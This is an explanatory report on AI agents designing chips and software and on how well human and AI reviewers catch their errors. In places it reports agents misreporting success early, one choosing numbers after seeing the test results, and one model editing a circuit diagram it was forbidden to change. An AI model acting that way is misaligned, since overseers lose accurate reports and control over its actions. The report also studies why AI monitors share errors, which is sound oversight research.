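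Agents design chips in the same loop as mechanical parts: they propose a design and evaluate it using established tools. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the start-up Verkor used this loop to design a small processor. People wrote a 219-word specification that called for the RISC-V instruction set, five processing stages, a target speed of 1.6 gigahertz and at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent worked out the rest of the design and wrote the code and tests.

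The agent checked the processor by running test programs on it and comparing the results with those from Spike, an established RISC-V simulator. In one test, the third value went to the wrong place. The agent examined the signals and found that the processor had carried out an instruction it should have skipped after a jump. The timing tools corrected the agent's mistaken belief that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, as if the circuit were a program that runs line by line.

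After 12 hours, the agent had a complete layout that ran at 1.48 gigahertz in the timing analysis, slightly below the target. This shows that an agent can get a simple processor through a long chain of tools, but not that the processor would work as a chip. The layout used ASAP7, a set of research data for a manufacturing process that no factory offers, and the tests covered only the behaviour that the chosen programs triggered. The 12 hours also cannot be compared with the 18 to 36 months that large companies need for a leading-edge chip, because such a chip is vastly more complex.

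Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced chip architects essential. When the specification left out the limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a significantly slower processor. Verkor's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that an agent built an accelerator for AI calculations in 80 hours. It also says that mistakes cost more than in software because a fault may require new masks for printing the chip, which cost an estimated $30 million or more in a 2-nanometre process.

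### One converter and three attempts

*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) reports three attempts at the same task, which gives a better idea of how such projects fail. The product was an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Yoshioka set the specification and the acceptance criteria. In each attempt, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs that generated the circuit and its layout. One agent received only the specification, one also received an older design without its confidential details, and one had to follow a set procedure. A stronger agent could help if these agents got stuck.

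The main requirement was a signal at least 60 decibels above noise and distortion in a simulation that included the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring.

| | Specification and older design | Specification only | Specification and set procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result after layout | 57.7 dB | 52.2 dB | 53.9 dB |
| Final result | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
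| Time to a finished design | 18.9 hours | not finished | 26.8 hours |
| Extra help | none | advice from Yoshioka and a stronger agent | a stronger agent |

All three circuits met the specification before layout but failed it afterwards. The agents then had to find the causes, such as wires that were too close to sensitive parts. The agent with the older design removed one electrical effect at a time until it found the wiring responsible, then rearranged the parts and predicted the new result to within 0.3 decibels. The agent with only the specification missed the main requirement by 0.1 decibels, and its circuit was also too slow when Yoshioka's tests assumed slower transistors.

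The agents sometimes reported success too early. The agent with the older design first measured 67.0 decibels after layout, which would have been a comfortable pass. The correct figure was 57.7, which was a failure. The error arose because the agent's tool had treated electrical coupling between wires as coupling to ground. In the unfinished project, the stronger agent reached 61.8 decibels, but only by waiting until it had seen the test results to choose the numbers that decode the output. A real chip could not use those numbers without calibration. Other errors included missing connections in a block that had passed the layout-versus-schematic check.

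A separate supervising agent helped catch these errors. It recalculated results from the raw simulation data and reran the layout checks instead of relying on the design agents' reports. It was also a language model, so it could have shared the design agents' misunderstandings, but recalculating a number is less likely to repeat them than rereading a report.

Yoshioka writes that the first design was finished without human intervention. This is accurate for the period after the start, but the agents had already been given layout advice from an experienced designer, area targets and three standard review requests. One of these requests was to look for anything that could pass the usual checks and still make the chip fail. An engineer without Yoshioka's experience might not have known what to ask. The simulations also left out noise and random differences between components, so the finished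 design still has to be manufactured and tested.

Such results could be harder to repeat in industry because companies often cannot send a factory's confidential process data to an outside AI provider. Yoshioka therefore also tested two models on university servers. Kimi K3 passed five of six smaller tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither could repair a faulty voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms, and MiniMax once edited a circuit diagram it was not allowed to change.

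### Autonomy levels and speed figures

Companies that sell chip-design software make much bolder claims about their agents. In June 2026, Cadence (2026) announced a "fully autonomous" virtual engineer at Level 5. In Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), a Cadence director more cautiously described the demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and most of the technology as advanced Level 4. Synopsys claimed Level 4 in March for a workflow from specification to RTL code, and later Level 5 for its long-running agents.

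Each company uses its own scale of autonomy. A Synopsys executive told Tom's Hardware that Level 5 means carrying out a complex workflow autonomously within limits set by people, who still control the crucial approvals. This fits the usual meaning of high autonomy, but a customer can't tell from the level how many approvals there are or how much work each one takes. Synopsys suggests that customers can intervene less as their confidence grows, which could weaken review. According to Tom's Hardware, no vendor has explained when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

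The reported speed gains are similarly hard to interpret:

| Company | Reported gain | What it covers | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | over 40 times faster | one loop of validating RTL code | not stated (at Nvidia) |
| Synopsys | up to 50 times faster | time to validated RTL code, compared with its own tools without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 2 times faster, up to 5 in selected cases | specification to verified RTL code, compared with a team's four to six months | Synopsys |
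| Altera | about 10 times in some areas | verification effort | Altera |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | productivity in writing RTL code | Fujitsu |

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) warns against comparing or multiplying such figures, because they cover different tasks and use different baselines. Even an accurate figure for one step can mislead people about the whole project. If verification takes half of a project's time and becomes 50 times faster, the project still takes 51% as long as before. Wang would rather measure the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change under the original requirements. That measure would include the review burden, which the vendors' figures mostly leave out.

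The gains are also less clear in physical layout. The Cadence director told Tom's Hardware that a single run of some layout tools takes days or weeks, so an agent gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. According to Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, AI reduced one task, moving a library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process, from ten months of work for eight engineers to one night. But he considers Nvidia "a long way" from having AI design a complete graphics processor.

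### Results in silicon

A layout that passes every check can still produce a faulty chip. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey, sponsored by a software vendor, in which respondents reported that only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. Most of the other projects had presumably also passed their simulations and layout checks. The figure depends on how respondents define success, but it is a useful baseline for agents' designs, most of which have been tested only with such checks.

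In *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that their agent designed an input/output ring, the set of cells around the edge of a chip that connects it to the outside. The ring worked in a chip manufactured in a 28-nanometre process. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it covers only one part of a chip that people and an agent designed together. On the researchers' own benchmark, just over 70% of the agent's rings passed both layout checks.

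A student competition came closer to producing complete chips. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes 11 designs that passed the final checks and went to a manufacturer, including an encryption circuit with its own processor. Students used a language model to write and revise the code, while standard tools determined whether each revision was acceptable. Mentors and professional engineers finalized nine of the designs. The paper rejects the conclusion that a language model designed a correct chip autonomously.

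Commercial use may soon provide better evidence. A Synopsys optimization tool from 2020 has contributed to more than 100 chips that went into production, according to Tom's Hardware, but the company's new agents were still in customer trials. The chip that AMD sent for manufacture with circuit changes by an OpenAI model could also provide evidence, if AMD reports which faults it finds and whether the model's changes caused them.

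### What selected successes show about failure rates

A successful project shows that an agent can do something at least once with a particular amount of help, but not how often it would fail. Suppose 30 teams each have an agent try a difficult project, and three succeed. If only those three teams publish, readers will see the three successes and none of the 27 failures.

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate for a team of agents that analysed more than 400 variations of a drone wing. Success meant that a simulation ran without a meshing failure, a solver problem or human help, not that the design was good. If the runs were independent, 400 successes would put the true rate of such technical failures below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. But variations of one wing are not independent, and a simulation can run without error even if the load is wrong.

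Reports that include failures are more useful, although they usually cover few attempts. One of Yoshioka's three attempts succeeded without extra help, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. Starostina and colleagues published all 20 sessions on the single bend. The best session lowered the strain by 22%. Ten sessions ended early because of spending limits or empty replies, and none of those lowered it by more than 6.2%. Many of the limits were only a dollar or two, so a company could avoid some of these failures by spending more.

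None of these reports follows a finished product in use, so they cannot measure escaped errors either. They mostly describe errors that somebody caught. A better study would choose its projects in advance, count every attempt and record all human help. For the wind foundation, the team could send the certifier several designs with scores from 60 to 91, without revealing the scores.

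## Experiments on human and AI reviewers

Experimenters measure a reviewer's detection rate (d in the formula for escaped errors) using work that contains known errors, usually ones they planted themselves. Psychologists have long done this with images, and researchers now do it with AI-written code. Hardly any of these experiments involve physical products, so engineers need to take some care when applying the results to products such as brackets and stents.

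### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Someone who reviews a finished bracket mostly risks errors of omission, because the agent has presented the design as correct.

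Researchers disagree about how far expertise protects people from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) reports that the review also found that the bias affects both experts and novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

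Later work found less automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on their own kind of task, and the bias was much weaker in the few other studies that did the same. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following wrong AI advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy. An engineer who reviews her own company's brackets presumably resembles the experts. But that experiment measured only how often people followed wrong advice, and noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned is probably harder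 than rejecting bad advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably. A design reviewer has stronger reasons to let a doubtful detail pass than these participants had, because rejecting a part such as a bracket can mean another round of simulation and a missed deadline.

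In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes operators who monitor automated factories and aircraft, a position similar to that of people who review AI systems' work. Even a highly motivated person, she notes, can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls it an "impossible task" for people to judge a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it decides better than they do.

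A design reviewer can take breaks, so loss of skill is the more serious problem for her. Bainbridge points out that knowledge fades without use and that the first people to supervise an automated plant still rely on what they learned by running it themselves. An engineer who has sized 200 plates may see at once that one is too thin, when a successor who has only approved plates may not.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. The false completions in *EngiWorld* go against the first part of this advice because they make failure look like success.

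### When errors become rare

Göpfert and colleagues expect review to weaken as errors become rarer, and psychologists have found this effect in people who search images. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people search much less accurately when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check, people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images rather than 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

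Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later looked at all 100 in a separate session, where half of the images showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

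These results support the claim that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but not that they miss more errors in total. In the baggage check, targets became 50 times rarer and the share that people missed grew fourfold, so a searcher checking the same number of bags would miss only about a twelfth as many targets. The higher miss rate therefore cancels only part of the benefit of a design agent that makes fewer errors.

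Reviewers also seem more likely to miss the rarer types of error. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). An engineer who finds a misplaced hole every week may still overlook a misread load, which she sees once in three years.

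Some of these misses come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct a hasty answer. This is good news for design offices, where a reviewer can usually reopen a drawing. Haste probably does not explain the whole effect, since the radiologists were doing their normal work and still missed 30% of the cancers.

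Most attempts to remove the effect have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists earlier attempts, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short periods when targets were frequent and telling people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattering known targets through the task and giving feedback reduced misses, but the benefit for each type of target depended on how often that type appeared among the known ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

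This qualifies the proposal by Yin and colleagues to plant errors and reward reviewers for catching them. If a design office plants only wrong dimensions, its reviewers will probably get better mainly at finding wrong dimensions, so it should also sometimes plant a load in the wrong place or leave out a load case. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. Telling reviewers that colleagues plant some of the errors should avoid most of this problem.

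### Programmers who checked an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* reports the most detailed recent measurement, in which 36 programmers each used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required checks did not catch. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee a correct result.

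The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference is time spent on the repair, so it does not prove that they would have fixed the defect in the other tasks with five more minutes.

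Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so delegating work to an agent every day apparently does not teach people how to check it.

The researchers also traced how far each review got:

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
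|---|---|
| The programmer relied on the required checks | 6 |
| The programmer made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The programmer tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the programmer did not realise it | 5 |
| The programmer recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The programmer fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of the failures therefore did not come from ordinary laziness. In 65 of 71 tasks, the programmers did more than they had to, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. One function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. For a bracket, rerunning the agent's simulation corresponds to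 the first check, and moving the load to the end of the extended arm corresponds to the second.

After the first three tasks, the programmers learned which of their solutions were wrong. They then fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. Their checks suited the task better and they interpreted the results more accurately, though they did not check more often. Practice with the set-up may explain part of this, and the tasks differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Still, telling reviewers which of their approved designs later failed would cost little, and many companies could do it from their warranty records. The programmers' average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09 after it.

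These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been important. An engineer who signs off on a pressure vessel has a lot at stake, but also has far more places to check for errors than someone reviewing a single function.

No controlled experiment seems to have measured how well engineers find errors in AI-made physical designs. The closest evidence is a case report, *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), in which a physicist and an AI system explored designs for a particle detector at a planned collider. The physicist corrected a factor-of-two error in a calculation, a circular argument about how to monitor an instrument, and several unsuitable choices of technology. Specialists find these kinds of mistakes by knowing the subject. Nobody planted the errors, so the number that the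 physicist missed is unknown.

### Whether explanations help

If reviewers often run the wrong test, an explanation from the agent might point them to the right one, but the evidence is mixed. According to Tan, Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people accept an AI system's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. *Trusting the Tool* cites later research finding that explanations reduce excessive trust when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

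If the agent's explanation stated the load, as the briefs in *MechFoundry* do, an engineer would see at once that the agent had assumed a folded arm and a pull of only 150 newtons. If the agent only praised the bracket's efficient shape and comfortable safety margin, she would have nothing to check. A company can require useful explanations by specifying which assumptions the agent must list.

Explanations also take effort to read. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help in understanding Java code increased programmers' workload, regardless of code size or programmer experience. The study suggests that programmers still had to understand the code themselves and also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own. Bainbridge cites a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then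 had to check the computer too.

An aid that takes less effort is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces excessive trust. An engineer could estimate the pull on the bolts before opening the agent's report, which takes about a minute and gives her 590 newtons to compare with the agent's 150. She could not do the same for the hundreds of values in the redesigned stent. The method suits the few numbers on which the rest of a design depends, but it requires someone who knows which numbers those are.

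### Why a second model is not an independent check

A company could also give the review to another AI system, which does not get bored but may make the same mistakes as the first. If each system errs with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both err on the same case is

P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Suppose two systems each err on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both err on 0.25% of cases. If the correlation is 0.5, both err on 0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75%, or about 2.6%, which is more than ten times as often. In 1,000 cases, the second system would then err on about 26 of the first system's 50 errors, compared with two or three if the errors were independent.

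Even people who have never met may not make independent errors. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, far more than independent errors would have produced. Some inputs were harder than others, so different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

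A person who looks twice can also repeat the same mistake. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants who searched the same images twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of certain displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

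The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is therefore not the ρ in the formula, and it does not measure how often both fail. It matters for review because a model that judges an answer tends to compare it with its own. If both models have misread the arm as folded, the plate matches what the reviewer expects, and the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer has made a different mistake, it will at least object, and a person may then investigate.

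Kim and colleagues found this pattern in models used as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they didn't know the answer themselves. A company that uses a cheap model to review a stronger design agent can therefore expect objections to good designs.

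Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement on which questions they get right is no evidence of a link. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

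which is zero for unrelated models and one for models that always agree. They also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers. Nine AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and part of this preference remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

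Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Their numbers may not carry over to design, because there are far more ways to get a bracket wrong than a question with three wrong answers. The trend is still a problem for anyone who plans to rely on AI reviewers, because the agents good enough to work without close supervision are probably also the ones whose mistakes other good models share. Tan sensibly concludes that people should measure how reliable agreement among models is before they trust it.

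### How many errors AI reviewers find

AI reviewers are still useful despite their shared errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about $0.30 per paper. The worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times did not reveal more errors, so the improvement came from using different models.

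The pooled result also shows that these systems' misses are far from independent. Litvak lists detection rates for 11 systems. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that all 11 would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates (0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70), or about 0.015%. At that rate, all 11 would have missed practically none of the 100 errors, but they all missed the same seven.

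All seven were omissions, meaning Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. The same weakness would be serious in product design, where a latent requirement is by definition missing from the text. An AI reviewer may detect that a load of 30 kg appears as 3 kg on the next page, yet fail to point out that nobody has considered a child hanging on the arm.

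Faults that depend on an industry's unwritten conventions are hard to find for a similar reason. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests with small programs that each contained one planted bug. One program made aircraft maintenance due only after a part had exceeded both its flying-hour limit and its cycle limit, although by convention exceeding either is enough. The code runs without errors and looks reasonable. AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on the model family and on how much of the convention a reader could infer from the code. Each experiment had only five programs, so the range is more informative than any average. Because the results varied so widely, companies may want to test an AI reviewer on their own past mistakes before trusting it with new designs.

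Results on scientific papers from other fields are similar. According to Litvak, the best set-up in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 71.6% of the planted errors. One of the systems found only about 47% of the small changes to mathematical symbols, which is a concern for drawings and calculations, where a single wrong symbol can be the only error.

AI reviewers can do better with tools. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), AI judges assessed other agents' work, either from a record alone or with access to the environment where the work was done. On one group of search tasks, access raised DeepSeek V3.2's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) from 51% to 83%, but on another group, a small GPT-5 model's recall fell from 63% to 59%. The large gain is consistent with Yoshioka's experience with a supervising agent that recalculated results instead of relying on reports.

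False positives have received much less attention. Litvak did not measure them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it found, but many of the comments that did not match a planted error may have been correct, since the original papers also had faults. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) reports false-positive rates for a design task in which people and AI models looked for usability problems in screenshots of software. The rate was 17% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT, compared with 0% to 14% for the human inspectors. Most of the models' false positives concerned visual details, such as aligned labels reported as misaligned, or were guesses about functions that a screenshot cannot show.

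### People and AI reviewers together

Companies will probably combine human and AI reviewers, with an AI system marking suspicious details and an engineer deciding about each. We lack recent measurements of such teams on engineering work. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports an older experiment in which an automated aid raised novices' detection rate, but not to the level of certified screeners. The screeners' own rate stayed the same with the aid, even though they followed its advice more than the novices did.

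The measured detection rates give a rough idea of the stakes. With 1,000 design decisions and an error rate of 1%, the design contains ten errors, and the escaped-error formula gives:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* | 17% | 8.3 |
| All programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* | 39% | 6.1 |
| Advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* | 57% | 4.3 |
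| Litvak's best AI system | 71% | 2.9 |
| All of Litvak's AI systems together | 93% | 0.7 |

The programmers reviewed code and the AI systems reviewed psychology papers, so the table cannot be used to compare how well they review. The second row is still concerning, because most of these programmers were trying and their detection rate was only 39%, about the same as the 40% used for careless review in the earlier example.

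The error rate of 1% is also an assumption. *Between the Commits* (2026) found that Claude introduced errors in 15 of 105 steps in which it wrote code (14.3%) and corrected them before saving the work. More of these errors were in the tests than in the code itself. At that rate, 1,000 steps would contain 143 errors. If the agent corrected none of them, a reviewer who caught 39% would miss 87.

Suppose an engineer who finds 39% of the ten errors works with an AI reviewer that finds 71%, and she accepts every correct warning. If their misses are unrelated, 1.8 errors escape (10 × 0.61 × 0.29). If she finds only errors that the AI reviewer also finds, 2.9 escape. Both results are much better than the 6.1 errors she would miss alone.

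False alarms can cancel the benefit of an AI reviewer. If it also objects to 5% of the 990 correct decisions, the engineer receives about 50 false warnings and seven correct ones, so only one warning in eight is correct. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. If she no longer searches for errors herself and dismisses half of the correct warnings along with the false ones, 6.5 errors remain, slightly more than if she had worked alone. To match her unaided search, she has to act on at least 55% of the correct warnings (39 / 71). She would at least preserve her own findings if she wrote them down before opening the AI reviewer's list.

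## Surveys and field data on the review burden

Most field data on reviewing AI-made work comes from software, where agents already write much of the code and public records show how people reviewed it. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, people propose changes to a program by submitting pull requests, which others can examine and discuss before somebody merges them. Researchers can later count the comments and revisions on each pull request and the days its review took.

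These records are a useful but imperfect guide for design offices. Engineers there also judge proposals they did not make, but mistakes in software are easier to catch and undo. A programmer can run thousands of tests on a change and reverse it the same day. If a company finds that the plate of its television bracket is too thin, it has to change the tooling and recall the brackets it has sold. A software team can therefore reasonably let through errors that a bracket maker should catch.

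### Review on public projects

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting results from studies of public projects. Some studies find that developers accept agents' changes less often than people's, while others find that they accept changes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents more often. The studies also disagree about whether agents' changes are larger.

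Agarwal and colleagues examined the full history of GitHub projects in an existing collection of agents' work. Developers merged agents' changes several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even per line of code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of changes written by people. Developers apparently trusted the new tools at first and then returned to their normal habits.

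This is fairly good evidence that review does not always become rarer as agents spread, but it does not show how carefully reviewers examined the changes. A 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, as Göpfert and colleagues would expect. Both results can be true if projects send more changes to reviewers and each reviewer examines them less closely.

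The comparison with people also depends on how researchers count the developer who started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems more useful for product design, because an engineer who assumed a folded arm when she set the task will probably not notice that the agent made the same assumption.

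Reviewers seem to need slightly more back-and-forth for AI-written code than for code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. Agents' changes could still attract less discussion overall, because the analysis does not include changes that nobody reviewed.

Review effort is also spread unevenly across changes. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes two typical outcomes: developers merge the change almost at once, or the agent goes through repeated failed revisions. A company that plans its review staffing around the average change will run short of reviewers when several difficult ones arrive together.

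Some projects leave part of the review to AI. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (vendor data) reports that more than 12,000 organizations run its AI reviewer on every pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found 248,641 AI-written changes with at least one AI review. One identifiable product wrote the change and a different one reviewed it in only about 45,000 of these cases. Models from the same company tend to share errors, and many of these reviews may therefore add less protection than their number suggests.

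Counts of comments and merges also leave out problems that appear later. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research that links coding agents with more complex code, which would make future changes harder to review.

### Ten months in one Microsoft project

The most detailed figures come from a vendor, Microsoft, which owns GitHub. It used GitHub's coding agent on the .NET runtime, which millions of developers rely on, and published results from May 2025 to March 2026. Only maintainers, who decide what goes into the runtime, could start the agent.

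| | Agent's changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 878 | 4,493 |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| Closed unused for every 100 accepted | 47 | 18 |
| Median number of comments on an accepted change | 10 | 7 |
| Accepted changes to which another person added code | 52% | 10% |
| Accepted changes that the team later reverted | 0.6% | 0.8% (includes simple bots) |

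Reviewing the agent's changes took more work. The team closed almost one change for every two it accepted, although some of the closed ones were experiments that nobody necessarily expected to use. A person also wrote some of the code in about half of the accepted changes, often because that was quicker than explaining the problem to the agent.

Quality does not seem to have fallen, but the evidence is limited. The team reverted three of the agent's 535 changes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 1.6%, so the agent's changes could be twice as likely to be reverted as the others. Counting reverts also misses incomplete work. The agent once correctly fixed a reported bug in decoding text, but a developer later found variants of the bug that the agent had not looked for. The team fixed those in a new change, so the agent's incomplete fix does not count as a failure.

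The two columns are also hard to compare because the maintainers selected narrower tasks for the agent and kept more of the work that needed judgement. Selection affects comparisons among the agent's own changes too. Changes that people added code to succeeded 86% of the time, and the rest 55%. People tend to repair a change that is nearly right and abandon a hopeless one, so the gap of 31 percentage points doesn't measure how much human help raises success.

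Another difficulty is that the tasks change along with the tools. The agent's success rate rose from 42% in the first month to about 71% in early 2026. Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote Microsoft's account, emphasizes better preparation, since at first the agent could not even download what it needed to compile code. But the models also improved, and the team learned which tasks to assign.

The mix of tasks alone can have a large effect on the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded in 84.7% of clean-up tasks and 54.5% of tasks to make the program faster. A team that assigned equal numbers of both would see a success rate of 70%, which would rise to 79% if it assigned four clean-up tasks for every performance task.

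Toub also describes how review can become a bottleneck. On a flight in January 2026, he used his phone to have the agent prepare nine changes. Each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of review, so he quickly created 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three changes were still open, partly because reviewers had not yet looked at them.

Over the whole period, however, the number of reviewers grew almost as fast as the number of changes the agent made. Changes rose from 24 in the first, partial month to 196 in February 2026, while reviewers rose from 12 to 80. But two people wrote 36% of all human comments, a weak point similar to that of a design office where only one engineer can judge fatigue in welds.

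About two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and Toub warns that such tests can confirm behaviour that is already wrong. A later correction then looks like a new error. An engineer who corrected the bracket's load but kept the agent's test with the folded arm would face the same problem.

### The Bun port

Larger projects show what developers do when nobody can read all the code. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was written in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026, Bun's creator had Claude agents translate its 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of model use. Anthropic makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is vendor data too.

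The median of Toub's nine changes added or removed 226 lines, so 30 to 60 minutes of review implies a reading rate of roughly 230 to 450 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read the original 535,000 lines. The Rust version, at about 780,000 lines, would take about 1,950 hours, or a working year. Sumner could have read only about 14% of it in 11 days, even without sleeping.

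Sumner relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers instead. Bun's tests are written in a different language from the program itself, so they could also run on the Rust version. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust version only after all the tests passed on every platform, and he made sure the tests were actually running.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others checked it for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

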